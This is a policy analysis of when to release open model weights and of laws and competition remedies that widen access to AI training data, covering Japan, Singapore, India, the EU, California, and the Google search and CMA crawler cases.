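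Whether spreading power makes people safer depends on the kind of harm. Software companies can repair a flaw once and protect millions of users, so many defenders with good tools may outweigh many attackers. But one group could start a pandemic that even many well-equipped defenders could not easily stop, and the more people who can start one, the more likely it is that somebody will. One can therefore favour open weights in general and, without contradiction, favour removing knowledge of dangerous viruses from the models.

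### The case for withholding weights

AISI stresses that releasing a highly capable hacking model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. This is a strong reason to wait, given how little anyone knows about the abilities of new models.

Tse and colleagues point out that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and that safety estimates are always less certain for open models than for closed ones. Z.AI also put its name to these claims, which gives them some credibility because the company is known for publishing weights. The framework leaves out the risk that an AI system might escape human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

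The best reply is that one developer's restraint may achieve little. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 closed, another company would probably have published a similar model within months, and the public would have lost the benefits in the meantime. This is a good argument about a single release, but it doesn't work well for industry-wide rules because every developer can use it. If they all do, the most dangerous abilities will become public as soon as anyone can build them.

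### Why delays matter

A developer can publish weights after a delay, rather than at once or never. Open models already trail closed ones. AISI puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months and calls it a time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool without safeguards.

Suppose a closed model can find a flaw in hospital software from January, and an open model can find it from June. If the software company uses the closed model and publishes a repair in March, hospitals have three months to install it before the open model can find the flaw. A hospital that takes until August is exposed for two months. The delay between the closed and open models protects people only if somebody finds the flaw and everyone affected installs the repair in time.

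Delaying the release of weights protects those with access to the best closed models much better than those without. A small software company that can't get or afford the best closed model receives a comparable tool on the same day as the attackers. Outside researchers have to study models that are several months old, and whoever controls the newest systems keeps an advantage. A longer delay reduces the danger from criminals but concentrates power further.

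Staged release aims to shorten the gap in access while still leaving time to prepare. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Small organisations would benefit more if the vetted group included maintainers of widely used free software, because one repair to that software protects everyone who installs it. But once Z.AI had published the weights, the security of other potential targets of attacks using GLM-5.3 depended on how well they had prepared.

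## Which policies would widen access to training data, and at what cost?

A copyright exception that lets anyone train on published work for free would give developers the cheapest access, but writers and artists would receive nothing. A compulsory licence with fees tied to revenue would cost newcomers almost as little and would pay creators something. India has proposed such a licence but not enacted it. Neither policy would give newcomers the search records and chatbot conversations that leading firms collect from their own users. Competition authorities have begun to open some of that data, so far mainly from Google's search engine.

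| Policy | Main example | Status in late 2026 | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exception for training | Japan and Singapore | In force | Copyright owners |
| Compulsory licence | India | Proposed, with no recent progress | Developers with revenue |
| Voluntary collective licence | Really Simple Licensing | Launched in 2025 | Developers that join |
| Public datasets | Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative | Nearly a million books released | Donors and taxpayers |
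| Duty to disclose training data | EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 | In force | Developers |
| Sharing of search data | US court order against Google | Under appeal | Google |
| AI opt-outs for websites | British order against Google | Google has until early 2027 to comply fully | Google |

### Free exceptions in Japan and Singapore

Since 2019 Japanese law has let people use a work without permission if their purpose is not to enjoy what it expresses or let others enjoy it. They can generally copy a novel so that a computer can analyse the words, but still need permission to print it for readers. The rule covers companies as well as universities, and copyright owners can't opt out as they can in the EU. The rule does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

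Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis" that covers commercial use. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it can't bypass a paywall, but a contract that forbids the analysis has no effect. The developer may share its copies only so that others can check the results or take part in joint research. A company can therefore train a model under this exception, but a non-profit could not rely on it to publish the same pages as an open dataset. Japan's rule permits use "in any way" that the purpose requires, which gives compilers of datasets more freedom.

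Under either rule, a start-up has the same right as Google to train on public web pages, and does not have to find or pay their owners. President Trump defended this kind of access in 2025, saying that paying for every article and book is "not doable". Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) report in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that the White House has since described training as fair use, but has left the question to the courts and suggested that Congress look into voluntary licences.

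Creators object that under a copyright exception they lose both payment and the right to refuse. Newcomers also have reason to worry, because the exception does not oblige websites to send their pages to crawlers. Peukert warns that people who feel exploited may restrict access to their work or contribute less. If publishers lose the legal right to refuse, more of them may turn to paywalls and network-level blocks, which would stop start-ups from collecting text they are legally allowed to train on.

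### India's compulsory licence

Under a compulsory licence, copyright owners must allow a use but receive a fee for it. Radio stations in many countries play recorded music on similar terms. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed such a licence for AI training. According to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, but would owe the owners royalties.

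The scheme would work in four steps:

1. A developer gets lawful access to a work, for instance by buying a book, subscribing to a database or visiting a public web page.
2. It trains on the work without asking. Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* explains that owners could not opt out, which removes the need for separate negotiations.
3. A central body sets the royalty, based on the developer's revenue.
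4. Copyright societies distribute the money each year.

The committee could instead have chosen a free exception, which technology companies favoured, or voluntary licences, which creators favoured, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee thought a free exception would leave creators, especially smaller ones, with little control or pay, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*.

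However, many small creators might not be paid under the committee's own plan either. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critical commentary, points out that only registered works would earn royalties. A newspaper can employ someone to register its articles, but a person who answers questions on a forum is unlikely to bother. Owners would also lose the power to refuse to license their work. That matters to a novelist who doesn't want AI trained on her books at any price, and to a company like Thomson Reuters, whose licensee may become its competitor.

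The plan has made little visible progress. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times reported in October that the committee had yet to prepare one (*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court gave the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI.

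Peukert recommends a similar licence for other countries. A public body would set the fee and adjust it as evidence emerged about how much different kinds of text improve a model. Peukert is a member of two German collecting societies, the kind of organisation that would distribute the money. Critics say that a fixed public price would discourage private deals. Peukert replies that a patchwork of exclusive contracts would be far worse for competition, but Radsch found that such contracts are very rare, which somewhat weakens this reply.

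### Voluntary collective licences and standard terms

Owners can also pool their rights without a new law. The US Copyright Clearance Center, Australia's Copyright Agency and Germany's VG WORT already offer licences for some uses of their members' works in AI. Under Really Simple Licensing, which web publishers and technologists launched in 2025, publishers attach machine-readable terms to their pages, and a collective organisation negotiates with developers and collects royalties. In *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, Public Knowledge hopes that this single point of contact will make licensing easier for small developers.

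Collective licensing could greatly reduce paperwork. If 100 developers each wanted to license the work of 1,000 publishers, they would need 100,000 separate contracts. If each developer and publisher signed once with a collective instead, they would need 1,100. By April 2026, companies had signed only about 280 licensing deals, according to a count cited by Jurcys and Fenwick.

A voluntary licensing scheme has trouble attracting the members who matter most. A large newspaper may expect a better price on its own, and a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to pay at all. If a collective signed up nearly every publisher, it could charge whatever it liked. Regulators would then have to supervise its prices, which would bring the scheme close to a compulsory licence.

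Lawmakers could take a smaller step and require anyone who sells an archive for AI training to publish a price list and sell to every qualified buyer. Owners could still choose not to sell at all, but a large firm could no longer buy exclusive use. This idea has little official support in the United States so far. Public Knowledge notes that in the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta declined to ban contracts that give Google exclusive access to publishers' content.

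AI companies could also pay according to use. Perplexity puts subscription revenue into a pool and gives 80 percent of it to participating publishers. Each publisher's share depends on how often people visit its site through Perplexity's browser and how often Perplexity's answers or AI assistant use its content. This works for articles that a chatbot looks up, but it is harder to apply to training because nobody can yet reliably measure how much a particular document contributed to an answer.

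### What a start-up, a university and a large firm would pay

How much a licence costs a newcomer depends mostly on how the fee is calculated. Suppose a country has 100 AI developers:

- five large firms with $40 billion in annual revenue each
- 50 start-ups with $20 million each
- 45 universities with annual research budgets of $10 million and no revenue from AI

A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $201 million a year. To raise the same amount with a flat fee, each developer would have to pay $2.01 million.

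| | Flat fee | 0.1% of revenue | Free exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each start-up | $2.01 million (10% of revenue) | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Each university | $2.01 million (20% of budget) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each large firm | $2.01 million (0.005% of revenue) | $40 million | Nothing |
| All creators together receive | $201 million | $201 million | Nothing |

The flat fee could also raise less money than creators hope. If it drove out every start-up and university, the five remaining firms would pay only about $10 million in total, unless the fee rose twentyfold.

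In this example, who benefits from a free exception depends on which fee it replaces. If a country replaced the flat fee with a free exception, start-ups and universities would get 95 percent of the savings. If it replaced the revenue-based fee, the large firms would get 99.5 percent. Carrier and Slater's argument that payment shuts out newcomers is therefore strong against flat fees and individually negotiated contracts but weak against revenue-based fees.

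Paying creators still conflicts with keeping entry cheap, but a revenue-based fee greatly reduces the conflict. The country could exempt all 50 start-ups and lose only $1 million of the $201 million. Or it could raise the rate to 1 percent, which would bring in ten times as much for creators and cost each start-up $200,000.

Revenue-based fees also have problems. A firm that puts AI answers into its search engine can argue that almost none of its advertising income comes from AI. A university that publishes a model's weights has no revenue to share, but companies may download the model and earn a lot from it. If only the developer owes the fee, a large firm could avoid it by funding a non-profit to train the model. If every company that uses the model owes it, someone has to find them all, and open models lose part of their price advantage.

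Individual creators may not notice the money either. If $201 million were divided equally among the roughly ten million web domains that appear in all three datasets in the 2024 audit, each domain would get about $20. A formula that pays more for text that improves models would help newspapers and medical journals but leave even less for everyone else.

The large firms could afford much more. Public Knowledge reports that publishers hope voluntary licensing will grow to as much as $30 billion within a decade, which would be less than half a percent of the estimated $7 trillion the industry may spend on AI infrastructure over the same period.

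### Public datasets from libraries and governments

A public body can avoid most of the licensing problem by releasing works that nobody owns or that the government owns. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative began in December 2024 with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2025 it released 983,004 public-domain books from Harvard's library, which Google had scanned years earlier. They contain about 242 billion tokens, over half as many as the filtered Common Pile, in more than 250 languages.

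The European Commission's 2025 action plan for AI adds data labs to publicly funded computing centres to collect and prepare data for developers. A plan written for the British government in January 2025 recommended assembling copyright-cleared British cultural and media material and licensing it internationally. Licensing could earn money for museums and broadcasters, but newcomers would have to buy a licence, whereas the text of Harvard's books is out of copyright.

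Digitisation is cheap by the industry's standards. At Google's cost per book, a government could scan five million more books for a one-time cost of $25 million to $125 million. Releasing the scans would benefit every developer, including university groups that could never afford a licence, and no living author would lose a sale if the works were old enough.

The age of the works is also the main weakness, as with the German Commons. Governments could add newer material such as court rulings, statistics and publicly funded research. They would first have to remove personal information, which is expensive and never entirely reliable. As with other open data, the largest firms could do the most with the text and might use it to negotiate lower payments to living writers, but here taxpayers would be paying for the text.

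### Duties to disclose training data

Disclosure laws let newcomers see which sources the leading firms used and let owners see whom to ask for money, but they don't open any data by themselves. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources in general terms. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small companies may list fewer, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

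California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI released since 2022 to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and the dates of collection, but it need not list domains. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets.

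The template is more useful to a newcomer, because a list of domains shows where to look for text, at least on sites that still allow crawlers. Jurcys and Fenwick cite critics who doubt that disclosure helps individual creators, since a freelance illustrator, unlike a large publisher, usually has no lawyers to act on the information.

Disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits, and those that disclose the most take the greatest risk. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Public Knowledge fears that this could lead to thousands of nuisance lawsuits over training that is fair use. Because lawsuits are most dangerous for start-ups, a small developer may write its training data summary as vaguely as the law allows.

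Some members of the European Parliament want to reverse this incentive. They have called for courts to presume that a developer used a work unless its records show otherwise, which would make secrecy riskier than disclosure. That would hurt small developers with poor records. A compulsory licence would instead make disclosure less risky, because a developer that admitted using a book would owe a known royalty rather than face an unpredictable claim for damages. Disclosure is therefore easier to require in a country that has already settled whether developers must pay.

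### Sharing Google's search data

Competition law can force companies to share data that no copyright reform would open. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, Judge Mehta ordered the company to share some data with qualified competitors. They would receive records of how people search and click, and a one-time copy of part of Google's index. The copy includes the addresses of pages and the dates when Google first found and last visited them, but not their stored text. A rival could skip much of the crawling needed to discover pages, but would still have to fetch them from sites that may refuse.

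The search and click data is more valuable, because a newcomer has no other way to get it at that scale. It is also more sensitive, since people search for information about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. The order therefore requires measures to protect users' privacy, and stronger protection usually makes the data less useful.

Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to schedule arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree about what the order means. Google accuses the government of demanding more than the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

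Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law, but neither took away its "competitive weapons". In September 2026, the judge in the second case, on advertising technology, declined to break up Google. Vaheesan works at the same institute as Radsch, so their similar criticisms aren't independent. But the US order does leave YouTube videos and people's conversations with Gemini untouched.

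British and EU rules take other approaches to the same data. Since June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, has required Google to let people transfer their own search records to another company for free. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) applies only with the user's permission. Requiring permission avoids the privacy objection, but it means a start-up has to persuade users one at a time. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised search and click data on fair terms.

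The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, predicted that the CMA's proposals for Google would "do little to open up distribution channels, make critical data available", or help competitors offer search services (KGI, 2026).

### Separate crawlers for search and AI

Googlebot collects pages for both search results and AI answers. Crawler separation would require Google to run two crawlers with different names, one for each purpose, so that a site could let in the search crawler and block the other.

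The main benefit of separate Google crawlers for search and AI is that site owners would no longer have to trust Google about how it uses their pages. With Google-Extended, Googlebot still fetches and stores a page, and the owner relies on Google to keep it out of training. With two crawlers, a service such as Cloudflare could block the AI crawler before it copied the page. In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel of Cloudflare call separating the crawlers the only path to a fair internet. Cloudflare would gain from the change because it sells the tools that sites would use to block the AI crawler.

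The CMA considered this remedy and rejected it. Its decision of 3 June, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), instead obliges Google to offer controls within the existing system. Publishers can stop Google from using their content to train its AI models and for grounding, which means using a page to answer a question when someone asks it. For AI answers within search, they can choose page by page. Google must not lower the ranking of publishers who use these controls, but it doesn't have to remove text that its models have already learned from.

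Cost was the deciding argument against requiring Google to split Googlebot into separate crawlers. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites, so a second crawler that fetched the same pages as often would increase total crawling by up to half. The CMA found that the extra load would be small for each site but would add up to a significant cost across all the sites in Google's index. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy. Microsoft, whose BingBot also has more than one purpose according to Cloudflare, agreed that it would be disproportionate.

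Publishers dispute the cost. Guardian Media Group told the CMA that a split crawler would show more clearly what Google collects and why. Other respondents pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that these work on a far smaller scale, with Google's image crawler making up only 3.3 percent of crawling. Many sites would block the AI crawler, so the real increase in traffic would probably be well below half.

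The CMA bars Google from paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but allows it to use copies of the site's pages in open-source datasets. OpenAttribution's *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) argues that this exception weakens the controls. DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, wanted to limit it to datasets whose compilers had followed British copyright law. The CMA kept the exception because such datasets are "available to anyone to use". As a result, the compilers of FineWeb and similar datasets don't have to check every page against British law before Google can use their data, but a publisher that wants to keep its articles from Google must also block Common Crawl.

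Google objected that the order could restrict it more than its AI rivals, but the CMA based its decision on Google's special position in search. The CMA expects an opt-out to make competition more equal by making Google negotiate for text, as newcomers must. This is the only way an opt-out helps newcomers, since it gives them no additional pages.

Publishers may also be afraid to opt out. AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, and some publishers told the CMA that they needed to appear in them. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote to a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that the CMA is ready to consider further measures, including payment for content, if the controls do not secure a fair exchange. A payment requirement would help publishers, and would cost newcomers nothing if only Google had to pay.

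Google plans to offer its new British opt-out controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. In 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI answers and of YouTube creators' videos in training, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). The controls may ease the concern about AI answers, but they do not settle the one about training on videos. If the Commission required Google to let rivals train on YouTube videos on the same terms, it would open far more data than any opt-out could, though creators might object just as strongly to rivals using their videos.

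### Wider access and hazardous data

Most of these policies don't distinguish dangerous text from harmless text. A copyright exception or compulsory licence determines whether a developer must get permission or pay, and the same rule applies to a cookery blog and to measurements of how a virus spreads.

Singapore's law and India's proposal both require lawful access, which offers a way to combine wide access with safety. If a government restricts a small set of hazardous biological data, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, a developer without approval has no lawful access and can't rely on the exception or the licence. Japan's exception has no explicit condition of this kind, so keeping such data out of training would depend entirely on a separate law.

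Public datasets allow more control, because the library or ministry can screen the material before release. The US order on search data goes further by requiring competitors to meet security standards before they receive the data. Governments could use the same approach for hazardous scientific data, but it is slow and favours organisations with the staff to apply. Using it for ordinary text would bring back the barriers that these policies are meant to remove.
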